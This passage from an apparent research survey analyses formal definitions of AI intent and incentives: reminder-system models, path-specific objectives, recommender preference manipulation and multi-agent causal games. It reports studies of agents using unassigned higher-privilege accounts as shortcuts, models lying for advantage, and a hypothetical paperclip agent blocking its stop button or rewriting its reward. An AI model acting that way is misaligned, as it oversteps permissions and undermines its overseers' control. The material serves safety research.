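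The two tests also work when there are three messages and the patient needs any two of them, so changing one message at a time has no effect. Adding any two messages brings the patient in, and removing any two keeps the patient away. Each pair is therefore a minimal set under both tests, so the system intends all three messages to arrive.

Subtractive intent gives the same minimal sets as the ICI in these models, but its threshold is stricter because the better policy must lose its whole advantage over the alternative policy. The alternative policy determines the threshold, so an analyst does not have to choose one. The stricter threshold helps when messages can fail. If each message arrives with probability 0.9 in the OR model, losing the email lowers expected utility only from 0.99 to 0.9. Sending nothing would give 0, so only the pair of messages meets the threshold for subtractive intent.

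Additive intent is more sensitive to small changes. With the same failure rate, a system that sends nothing scores 0.9 if the email's effects are guaranteed. This is slightly less than the 0.99 it gets from sending both messages, so additive intent applies to the pair rather than to each message. If a penalty of 0.1 for sending a reminder lowers the 0.99 to 0.89, each message is again sufficient alone.

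Whether the system intends a message also depends on how the definition treats ties. Carey shows that additive intent matches Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's intention to affect a variable, but his appendix restates their condition with a strict inequality. Under that version, the system would intend neither message in any of the three models, because the guarantees make sending nothing only equally good, not better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original condition and Carey's main definition both allow equality.

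### A donor with several sufficient reasons

Some agents have more reasons to act than they need. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for a newsletter, which she does not care about. In their version, no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. Suppose instead that each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and donating costs 1, so any one of them would be enough. Donating is then worth 6 − 1 = 5, and keeping the money is worth 0.

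| Benefits changed | Keeping the money, with these benefits guaranteed | Donating, with these benefits removed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 3 |
| Two | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 6 | −1 |

Alice intends the three benefits together under both tests. Keeping the money becomes at least as good as donating only when all three benefits are guaranteed, and donating stops being better than keeping the money only when all three disappear. The newsletter doesn't affect either comparison, so it is never part of a minimal set.

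Each benefit alone is enough reason for Alice to donate, so if one were guaranteed, she would still donate for the other two. If donating cost 3, any two benefits would form a minimal set, and if it cost 5, any one would. She intends all three benefits at each of these costs. The size of the minimal set depends on how far the total benefit exceeds the cost, not on how much she cares about any one benefit.

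The two tests agree because the benefits add up. A tax deduction is worth 2 to Alice whether or not she gets the other benefits, so adding it to one policy has the same effect as removing it from the other. The tests can disagree in the reminder models because the value of one message depends on whether another arrives.

Minimal sets can also leave out something the agent clearly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job each add 10 to the student's utility and studying subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. The grades alone therefore form a minimal set, and under this definition the student does not intend to get the job. Subtractive intent gives the same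 result.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring and assigning the grades' value to it. The job and the sense of accomplishment then form a minimal set, so the student intends the job after all, although nothing about the student has changed. As with actual causation, the result depends on which variables the analyst includes.

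### An aim that a backup would have achieved anyway

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model, under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The converse is false, although Carey describes the result as an equivalence. For example, Bob's fire was an actual cause of the damage to Alice's car, but he did not intend that damage.

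They then derive the corollary that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in any setting where that outcome is the same under every policy. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) repeats the principle that agents cannot intentionally cause what they cannot influence, and applies the definition of intent to algorithm design.

A story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenges the corollary. Jones poisons Smith's drink, and Smith dies. Black also wants Smith dead, and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones had not used the poison. In many versions, Jones does not know this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that Jones intends the death even if Black is certain to succeed. The corollary implies that if Jones knew Black was certain to succeed, he could not intend the death, because Smith would die whatever Jones decided.

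The printed proof of the corollary uses the but-for test, under which a decision cannot be an actual cause of an outcome that no decision would change. However, the definition of actual causation in the same appendix lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values. If the analyst holds fixed that Jones does not shoot and then removes the poison, Smith lives. The poisoning is therefore an actual cause of a death that would have happened anyway, so the proof does not account for preemption.

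Minimality excludes the outcome in the sleeping user example. The outcome is the same under both policies, so guaranteeing it adds nothing and the analyst can drop it from the set. This reasoning can fail when the set contains another variable that affects the outcome.

Suppose Jones gains 10 from Smith's death, and poisoning costs him 1 and shooting costs him 3. Let D be 1 if he uses the poison, J be 1 if he shoots, and S be 1 if Smith dies:

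$J = 1 - D, \quad S = D \text{ or } J, \quad U = 10S - D - 3J$

Poisoning Smith is worth 9. The table shows what refraining is worth under different guarantees.

| Guaranteed while Jones refrains from poisoning | Does Jones shoot? | Does Smith die? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Smith's death | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| No shooting | No | No | 0 |
| Both | No | Yes | 10 |

Refraining is at least as good as poisoning only when both guarantees hold, so the two form a minimal set. By Ward and colleagues' definition, Jones intentionally causes the death, even though neither policy changes whether Smith dies. This is a counterexample to the corollary. The theorem about actual causation is still true, because holding the other guaranteed variables at their actual values repairs its proof.

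The result depends on Jones's dislike of shooting. If he disliked shooting no more than poisoning, refraining would be at least as good from the start, and he would intend nothing. This suggests that a Jones who knows about Black uses the poison only to avoid shooting. Subtractive intent gives the same answer. If he used the poison and still had to shoot, his utility would be 6, below the 7 he gets by refraining, so avoiding the shooting is a minimal set by itself.

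The pattern reverses in the backup model. Subtractive intent includes the backup text B, even though B is 0 whether or not the system sends a reminder, while additive intent excludes it. Neither test guarantees that an agent intends to influence only what its choice of policy can change.

Requiring the outcome to differ between the two policies in the setting concerned would restore the corollary. But then, if Jones were certain that Black would succeed, he would not intend Smith's death, contrary to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's judgement. The problem does not arise if Jones has never heard of Black, because in Jones's own model Smith dies only if Jones uses the poison.

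### Inferring intentions from behaviour

These calculations require knowing the agent's utility and beliefs, which are hard to determine from a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version. The experimenter guarantees an outcome, lets the agent adapt, and checks whether its policy changes. The same minimality conditions apply.

The behavioural version matches the original definition if the agent chooses an optimal policy under every intervention, and keeps its old policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition matters when the two policies are tied. In the OR model, a system that can send reminders without penalty loses nothing by sending one after the email's arrival is guaranteed. If the system keeps sending them, the experimenter sees no change and may conclude that it never intended the email to arrive. A small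 penalty for each reminder would break the tie.

The test resembles additive intent because the experimenter adds guarantees. Guaranteeing one outcome at a time can miss intentions that involve several outcomes. In the AND model, a system whose email is guaranteed still has to send a reminder to get the text through. Similarly, Alice would keep donating after the tax office promised her the deduction.

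Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents trained on the video game CoinRun, including the one that ignored a coin placed directly in front of it. In that agent's training levels the coin was always at the far right, so its behavior there could not show whether it intended to get the coin or to reach the end. Agents trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of them, which is evidence that they intended to get the coin. If an agent's behavior does not change, the evidence is weaker, since the agent may also fail to adapt because it has never met the new situation.

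It is debatable whether agents with no model of their environment have beliefs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a definition by the legal scholar Duff, under which someone acts with intent if they want an outcome, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not require planning, so an agent might meet it through training that reinforces whatever leads to reward. The paper concedes that saying such an agent has beliefs may stretch the idea of belief too far.

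### The GPT-4 demonstrations

Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They guaranteed outcomes by adding information to the conversation.

| GPT-4's original behaviour | What the new prompt fixed | What GPT-4 then did | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told a user with a possible heart attack to get emergency help and not to self-treat | An ambulance was on its way | Recommended chewing aspirin | It intended the user to get medical help |
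| Hinted at a yellow fruit, after an instruction to make the user say "banana" | The user said "banana" | Stopped hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| The same hints | The user said "apple" | Kept hinting | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |
| Translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | The user already knew how to make C-4 | Refused to translate | It intended the user to learn how to make C-4 |

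In another version, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" until the user said it, then moved on to "banana". This is consistent with GPT-4 intending the user to say "monkey" as an intermediate step.

The conclusion about C-4 is doubtful, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the French text as instructions for C-4 until the user mentioned it. Causing the user to learn the recipe would then be unintentional, as when a man runs over a pedestrian without realising that the victim is his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the word "C-4" may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In that case it may have intended to instruct the user.

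The added sentence specifies what the user knows, but it also mentions an explosive. A useful control would say that the user does not know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal would have nothing to do with the guarantee. The "apple" prompt is this kind of control for "banana".

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes how easily a change of context changes a language model's beliefs, and how readily models treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A prompt intended to fix one outcome can therefore also alter the agent's beliefs or goals. The GPT-4 results are early demonstrations based on individual conversations, and they show more about how to run the test than about how reliable it is.

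### Tests on newer models

More recent experiments use tighter controls, although most test particular behaviours and do not calculate minimal sets. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) starts with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies doing so, but it does not choose the denial for its effect on anyone.

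A language model's answer can change through the same kind of accident, because models usually pick each word at random from a weighted list. Shkolnikov therefore compares the scores a model gives to the possible answers before it picks one. He also distinguishes lies that benefit the model from those that don't. A model that has traded can protect its gains by denying the trade, but a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If a model favours only the lie that benefits it, the benefit probably contributes to its preference.

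Shkolnikov tested two families of open-weight models on guessing games and stock trading, and found that some behaviour looked deceptive without the supposed mechanism behind it. Other interventions showed that what the recipient already knew could affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. This is close to a subtractive test, because a lie has little effect on the beliefs of a recipient who already knows the truth. Shkolnikov adds that even a model that lies for advantage may have taken the strategy or the goal from its prompt or training, as GPT-4 took the goal of eliciting "banana" from its instructions.

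Irrelevant changes can affect behaviour too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a grid world. The agent coped with transformations that left the task equally difficult, but reacted to goal-like objects that had no bearing on the task. An experimenter who treated every change in behaviour as a sign of intention would misread these reactions.

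Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, instead propose measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional agent in general. They would score purpose, foresight, volition, persistence and coherence from 0 to 4 and average the scores. They have not yet tested the method, and a high average would not show which outcomes the system intends.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether agents take shortcuts because the shortcuts are useful. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to submit a training job before a deadline, and can either request priority or use a higher-privilege account that nobody assigned to it. Eight versions of each task vary one condition at a time. The shortcut is allowed in two of these versions,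 but helps with the task in only one of those two. An agent that takes the shortcut because it helps should stop taking it when it no longer does.

Across 1,680 runs, the models took shortcuts or interfered with controls in 86, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure, while still forbidding the shortcut, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues label types of action and do not claim to identify the underlying cause. Still, the increase is what one would expect if some models took the shortcut as a means of finishing the task. The increase also means that a model's restraint while the official procedure works is weak evidence about what it will do when that procedure fails.

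## Removing an incentive when another path to the goal remains

A designer can try to remove an unwanted instrumental control incentive (ICI) by changing the agent's objective. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a general way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. A path-specific objective scores the agent as if its decision could not affect a chosen variable. The agent can still influence that variable, but doing so no longer improves its score.

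The method is meant for variables that Farquhar and colleagues call delicate, meaning that a good reward for them is hard to write and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to decide which beliefs its recommender should encourage. Another is the part of a computer that calculates the agent's reward, because an agent that tampered with it could also erase any penalty for tampering.

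### Scoring the recommender on hypothetical clicks

Let Z be the delicate variable and $\bar{d}$ a default decision. The path-specific objective scores each decision d by

$U_{d,\,Z_{\bar{d}}}$

which is the utility of choosing d when Z has the value that the default decision would have given it. The nested counterfactual from the ICI test thus becomes the objective itself, so no path leads from the decision through Z to the agent's score. By the graphical criterion, an agent trained on this score has no ICI on Z.

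An early application was the predicted-click reward that Carey and colleagues proposed for the recommender. In a later version, Carey uses "hypothetical clicks", the clicks the chosen posts would get from a user whose opinions had been formed by inert posts. The table applies this to the recommender model, with apolitical posts as the inert posts.

| User | Posts shown | Expected clicks | Expected hypothetical clicks |
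|---|---|---|---|
| Does not dislike politics | Political | 5.75 | 4.25 |
| Does not dislike politics | Apolitical | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Dislikes politics | Political | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Dislikes politics | Apolitical | 3.25 | 3.25 |

The recommender no longer has an ICI on opinion, but its best policy has not changed. It still shows political posts to everyone who does not dislike politics, and a quarter of all users still end up with strong opinions that apolitical posts would not have given them. Political posts raise these users' clicks by one even without any change of opinion, which is enough to make the posts worth showing.

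Let b be the number of clicks that political posts add directly. Their effect on opinion adds another 1.5 clicks, so the ordinary recommender shows political posts when b is above −1.5, and the redesigned one shows them when b is above 0. The redesign therefore changes the posts only if b is between −1.5 and 0. In the table, b is 1 for the first group and −2 for the second. If political posts directly reduced the first group's clicks by one instead of adding one, the ordinary recommender would still show them because of their effect on opinion, but the redesigned one would stop.

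### Estimating the missing quantity

Nobody can observe hypothetical clicks, because once a user has read political posts, their clicks reflect the opinions those posts produced. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that if the model were trained on ordinary user histories, its predictions would instead include the effects of earlier posts.

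The problem gets harder when the agent acts repeatedly. An early post may affect how often the user comes back, which in turn affects both later clicks and later opinions. The objective has to count the first effect and ignore the second, so it needs the user's visits to take two different values at once. No experiment can arrange that. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate the objective in a simulation, and offer three ways to choose the value they impose on the delicate variable:

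- A policy baseline simulates how the variable would change under a policy the designer trusts.
- A state baseline applies a rule for how the variable usually changes.
- A fixed state keeps the variable at its current value.

If the imposed value depends on the agent's decision, even indirectly, the instrumental control incentive returns. The original recommender redesign used a fixed state, since it froze a model of the user's opinions.

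*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate a policy baseline from records of what users saw and clicked. The main assumption is a known choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item on a list. In the paper's formula, the probability grows exponentially with how well the item matches those preferences. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and the choice model converts the estimate into a prediction of the next click. Training improves the estimates by comparing these predictions with real clicks.

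To estimate what a user would have preferred under a different recommender, one network infers the user's starting preferences from their later clicks. A second network then simulates the other recommender's lists and the user's choices step by step, and averages over many runs. This works only if the starting preferences capture enough about the user and the records cover recommenders varied enough for the network to predict the effects of a new one. Different preferences can also lead to the same choices, and then clicks alone cannot distinguish them.

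Carroll and colleagues defend the choice model as almost unavoidable, because neither preferences nor the way they change can be observed. Earlier studies had assumed a complete model of how preferences change, which is a much stronger assumption. Designers may also be able to detect a wrong choice model because it predicts clicks badly, and then improve it.

### The experiments of 2022

In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, while an agent whose objective fixes the person's position on the path takes the long one.

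The objective changes behaviour here because pushing increases the agent's reward only by moving the person. The agent still reacts if the person ends up in the river for another reason. When the experimenters made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, so its average reward was 1.43.

The second experiment used a simulated recommender with ten user types and ten article types. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty. Across 2,000 training steps and 100 repetitions, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two, and none of the three added more than 15%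 to the training time.

Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations shifted them, and an accurate recommender shifts them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Preferences in this simulation were not stable. Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a variable is stable, although one example is enough to show that it is not.

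Carroll and colleagues also used simulated users. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were around 80° or 270°, which gave recommenders an incentive to shift preferences there. The networks learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The researchers compared ordinary recommenders with penalized ones, whose objective included two extra scores. These measured how well the items users chose would have suited their starting preferences and the preferences they would have had after random recommendations.

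| Recommender | Actual engagement | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, ordinary | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement and moved users furthest from what they had wanted at the start. Penalizing it reversed this, but engagement fell by about 30%, more than the "slight expense" that Carroll and colleagues describe.

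These recommenders trained on the true model of the users, which no company would have. The penalty worked almost as well when a long-term recommender trained on the learned model instead. But the learned model overestimated the ordinary version's total across the three scores, at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked penalized recommenders above ordinary ones, so it was more useful for comparing designs than for measuring how much harm one would do.

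The extra scores resemble hypothetical clicks, but the objective still includes actual engagement, so a path still runs from the posts through the user's actual preferences to utility. The penalty works against the incentive to shift those preferences but does not remove it.

In his 2024 thesis, Carey treats the two papers as complementary, with path-specific objectives as the remedy and Carroll and colleagues' assumptions as one way to calculate them. He leaves open the question of when a delicate variable can withstand unintended influence.

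### The reminder system under a path-specific objective

Suppose the clinic treats the email as delicate, with no reminder as the default decision. The objective then holds X1 at 0. In the OR model, sending a reminder still scores 1, because the text alone brings the patient in, and sending nothing scores 0. So the system sends the reminder, and the email arrives as before.

| Model | Held at its value without a reminder | Score for sending | Score for not sending | Optimal decision |
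|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email as the only mediator | X1 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| AND | X1 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| OR | X1 | 1 | 0 | Send |
| OR | X1 and X2 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Backup | X1 | 1 | 0 | Send |

With a single mediator, the same change leaves the system indifferent to sending reminders. It may stop, but it has no reason to unless sending them has some drawback. In the backup model, the objective is calculated as if the email were missing, so the system gets credit for a backup text that the clinic never sends, because the email actually arrives.

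In the OR model without failures, the email had no ICI to remove. If each message arrives with probability 0.9, the email has an ICI of 0.09, and the new objective removes it. Sending a reminder then scores 0.9 instead of 0.99. Suppose sending one also subtracts c from the score. The agent sends the reminder under the ordinary objective when c is below 0.99, and under the new one when c is below 0.9, so its decision changes only when c is between 0.9 and 0.99. In the AND model, the agent sends the reminder under the ordinary objective when c is below 0.81, but under the new one any positive c is enough to stop it.

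Removing an incentive therefore may not change behaviour. The agent changes its decision only if its remaining reasons are too weak to support that decision alone. If the system can choose between the messages, it may switch to the text, even when the text costs more. The clinic could treat both messages as delicate, but then the system would have no reason to remind anyone.

### The player who sees a mace

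*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raises a different objection to the recommender redesign. Its example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, blames their own cheaper weapon and buys the expensive one. To stop this manipulation, a designer could score the matching algorithm on what players would have bought if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

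This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns the same sword skills from either opponent, and only the player's ranking of the swords differs. With the original ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so the algorithm gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

If an equally flashy mace replaces the sword, an opponent with a mace changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player how to use one. The new objective depends on what a player with mace skills and the original ranking would buy, but no such player appears in the data.

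| Player's ranking | Player's skill | Found in the data? | Purchase if ranking decides | Purchase if skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sword | Yes | Longsword | Longsword |
| Favours the mace | Mace | Yes | Mace | Mace |
| Original | Mace | No | Longsword | Mace |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly. If the algorithm learns that ranking decides, the redesign works. If it learns that skill decides, it keeps matching players with opponents who carry maces, and their rankings change as before. A larger data set might include a few players in the third row, but they could be very unusual, like the artist Armstrong and Gorman imagine, who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm might then base its treatment of every player on this artist.

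The example combines two problems. The first is a lack of evidence, which an experiment could fix, for instance by teaching some players to use a mace without making them lose to one. The second, which would remain even with perfect evidence, is that skill alone may be enough to sell the mace. In that case, the situation resembles the OR model, and the algorithm's choice of the mace helps sell it regardless of any effect on rankings.

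Everitt replied in a comment on the post that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still change it as a side effect, especially when the variable and utility are statistically dependent. The incentive captures only the agent's instrumental goals, and he and his co-authors had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer.

Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than this suggested, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt agreed that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there. His reply defends the definition, since an algorithm that sells maces by teaching skills is not using rankings as a means, but it doesn't make the redesign adequate for someone who wanted players' rankings left alone. Farquhar and colleagues later accepted this limit by making stability a condition for safety.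 In their example, a user finds radicalizing content the most interesting, so a recommender with no incentive to influence the user's beliefs would radicalize them anyway.

### Direct and indirect incentives

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman gave an example in which the redesign helps. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a user who ignores one suggestion leaves. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest.

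Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. The redesigned recommender predicts clicks as if the user's original opinions stayed fixed. Under that assumption the panda posts would get only 0.66, so it shows cats. Holtman adds that if every available post changes opinions, no objective can prevent the change. He also doubts that real sites could learn users' original opinions accurately. Training on one post per user, as Carey and colleagues had suggested, would leave the sites with far less data.

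*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes direct incentives, which this kind of redesign removes, from indirect ones, which come from another path to the goal. (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use these terms differently.) Holtman's example is a powerful paperclip-making agent with a stop button. The agent plans its actions in an imaginary world where pressing the button does not stop it, so it has no direct incentive to keep people away from the button. But it might find that it could make more paperclips by threatening people until they help, and that threats work better on people who cannot reach the button. It would then have an indirect incentive to block their way.

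In a second design, people can update the agent's reward function through a terminal. An ordinary agent could make ten paperclips for a reward of 10, or type in a new function that gives an enormous reward for doing nothing. It chooses the new function. Holtman redesigns the agent to judge all future outcomes by the function currently in the terminal, which makes producing paperclips the better choice.

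The agent is now indifferent to the terminal's future signal, but it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. In a CID with separate variables for the signal and the hardware, the hardware would still have a path to utility. Holtman suggests building the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier-to-obtain source of metal nearby. His earlier *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a similar limit. Making an agent indifferent to its stop button does not remove a separate incentive in its ordinary reward to press or disable the button, although the prospect of losing enough production can outweigh that incentive.

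In the OR model, the system sends the email only because the same decision also sends the text. The email is therefore a side effect and fits neither category. Making it harder to exploit, as Holtman does with the terminal, would not stop it from arriving.

### Penalizing the change

An impact measure, such as the penalty for changing users' opinions, applies whether or not the change helps the agent. In the OR model, suppose the clinic subtracts λ from utility whenever the email arrives. Sending the reminder then gives a utility of 1 − λ, and sending nothing gives 0. A penalty above 1 therefore stops the email, but it also stops the text, so the patient stays away. If the system could send the text alone, any positive penalty would make it drop the email, and the patient would still come. A path-specific objective would leave such a system indifferent between sending the text alone and sending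 both.

As with the recommender, the penalty works by creating an ICI. If λ is 0.5, the system sends the reminder and gets a utility of 0.5. Its utility would rise to 1 if the email were set to the value it would have had without a reminder.

Penalizing change from a baseline can cause trouble when the variable ought to change. If the baseline is a user's starting preferences, a recommender gains by keeping the user from developing new interests, even ones unrelated to the site. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their first extra score has this problem. The second, based on random recommendations, allows some natural change but still penalizes improvements that random recommendations would not have produced.

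Impact measures have an advantage in the mace example. A designer can measure how each opponent changes players' rankings, because both kinds of match occur, and penalize the algorithm accordingly. The designer doesn't need to know what a player with mace skills and the original ranking would buy, but does need a way to measure rankings and a penalty large enough to outweigh the profit from selling maces.

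Carey recommends choosing between the two remedies according to the problem designers want to prevent. If a recommender might manipulate its users, he favours a path-specific objective, which leaves them free to discover new interests. If designers know what value a variable should keep and want to prevent drift from any source, he favours an impact measure. For example, when content creators spread political extremism, designers may want the recommender to actively suppress extremist posts. A path-specific objective would give it no reason to do so.

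Even for manipulation, a path-specific objective is enough only if the designer is concerned solely with the recommender's incentive. A designer who cares about the effect on users, whatever the incentive, needs to penalize that effect or limit which posts the recommender can show.

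## Outcomes that several agents can each bring about

Sometimes several agents each make a decision that could have produced the same outcome on its own. Suppose three neighbours see smoke coming from an empty house, and a call from any one of them will bring the fire brigade. If all three call, no single call makes a difference, but the house would burn down if nobody called.

Each neighbour decides partly based on what the others are likely to do. A diagram that treats one neighbour as the agent and the other two as ordinary variables with fixed equations leaves this out.

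### Causal games

Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams assign every decision and every utility to a particular agent. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, also require the arrows to be causal whatever policies the agents follow, and call the result a causal game. A structural causal game also has an equation for everything except the decisions, so a SCIM is a structural causal game with one agent. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, instead start from a structural causal model and build a game whose moves are interventions on the agents' variables.

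With several agents, one agent's best policy can depend on the others' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected utility by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria, and a causal question may have a different answer in each. Hammond and colleagues therefore report the whole set of answers, or ask whether something is true in every equilibrium or in at least one.

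The main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A degree lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2, and a job raises either's by 5. The firm sees whether an applicant has a degree, but not whether they are lazy. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In one equilibrium, the worker never goes to university, the firm hires only applicants without degrees, and the worker's payoff is 5. In another, the worker always goes, the firm hires only graduates, and the worker's average payoff is 3.5.

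### Interventions before and after agents choose their policies

Suppose the government forces the worker to go to university. If the firm doesn't know this, it keeps its old policy. In the equilibrium where the firm hires only people without degrees, the worker pays for a degree, gets no job and ends up with −1.5 on average. If the firm knows in advance that everyone will have a degree, its best policy is to hire graduates, and the worker gets 3.5.

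Hammond and colleagues call the secret change a post-policy intervention because it happens after the agents have settled on their policies. The announced change is a pre-policy intervention. In a diagram with mechanism nodes, the secret change alters the worker's decision, while the announced change alters the worker's policy node, so the firm can adjust its own policy in response.

Predicting the effect of a regulation can require modelling how agents change their policies in response. Hammond and colleagues model the UK home insurance market with two insurers and a customer who can switch between them at a cost. The insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. If each insurer has to charge everyone the same price, the model predicts prices of £288 and £250, and the average customer is £28.88 worse off. Prices rise because the insurers gain more from charging loyal customers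 a higher price than from competing for new ones. If switching also becomes free, both insurers charge £224 and the average customer gains £20. An analyst who held the insurers' policies fixed would have missed these price changes. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is very simple, so it shows how a rule could backfire rather than what would happen in the real market.

### Three neighbours and a fire

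Let $D_i$ be 1 if neighbour i calls the fire brigade, and let X be 1 if the brigade comes. Its arrival is worth 1 to each neighbour, and a call costs the caller c:

$X = D_1 \text{ or } D_2 \text{ or } D_3, \quad U_i = X - cD_i$

Hammond and colleagues restate the single-agent definition of the instrumental control incentive (ICI) and leave its extension to games for future work. They warn that such extensions are not straightforward. For example, information never hurts a single agent, but it can hurt an agent in a game if the others know it has the information. A simple way to test for an ICI in a game is to fix the other agents' policies at an equilibrium and apply the single-agent definition to the remaining agent. The results below come from this method, not from a paper.

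If calling does not lower a neighbour's utility, all three neighbours calling is an equilibrium. If any one of them stayed silent, the brigade would still come, so none of them has an ICI on its arrival. But if we treat the three as a single agent that chooses all the calls, that agent has an ICI on the arrival. If it had chosen silence, the brigade would not have come, and the brigade's absence would have reduced the group's total utility from 3 to 0.

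When calls are free, any set of policies under which at least one neighbour is certain to call is an equilibrium, including the one where all three call. If only the first neighbour calls, that neighbour has an ICI on the arrival and the other two do not. So an analyst has to specify whether the incentive must appear in every equilibrium or in at least one, as with an agent that makes several decisions.

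If a call costs 0.1, all three calling is no longer an equilibrium, because each neighbour would prefer to leave it to the others. It is an equilibrium for exactly one neighbour to call, but the neighbours may have no way to agree on who that should be. In the symmetric equilibrium, all three randomise in the same way. Let q be the probability that a neighbour stays silent. A call makes a difference only if both of the others are silent, which has probability q². Neighbours are willing to randomise only if this benefit equals the cost:

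$q^2 = 0.1, \quad q \approx 0.316, \quad q^3 \approx 0.032$

The brigade therefore fails to come with probability 0.032. Each neighbour now has only a small ICI on the brigade's arrival, since a single call raises the chance of arrival from 0.9 to 1. If all three stayed silent, the chance would fall from 0.968 to 0.

The figure of 0.1 comes from the cost of a call and does not measure how much the neighbours depend on one another. With ten neighbours, each stays silent with probability 0.774, and the chance that nobody calls rises to 0.077. One more call still adds exactly 0.1, because the neighbours become less likely to call until the benefit of a call equals its cost.

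The ICI also keeps the other neighbours' policies fixed, so it measures the effect of a post-policy intervention. The table shows the chance that the brigade comes if the first neighbour's phone is broken.

| Equilibrium | Phone works | Phone broken, others unaware | Phone broken, others know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls are free and all three call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls cost 0.1 and only the first neighbour calls | 1 | 0 | 0.99 or 1 |
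| Calls cost 0.1 and all three randomise | 0.968 | 0.9 | 0.99 or 1 |

If the other two know about the phone, they play a game between themselves. One of them calls for certain, or each stays silent with probability 0.1, in which case the probability that neither calls is 0.01. In the last row, losing one possible caller makes it more likely that somebody calls, provided that the others know.

### Degrees of responsibility

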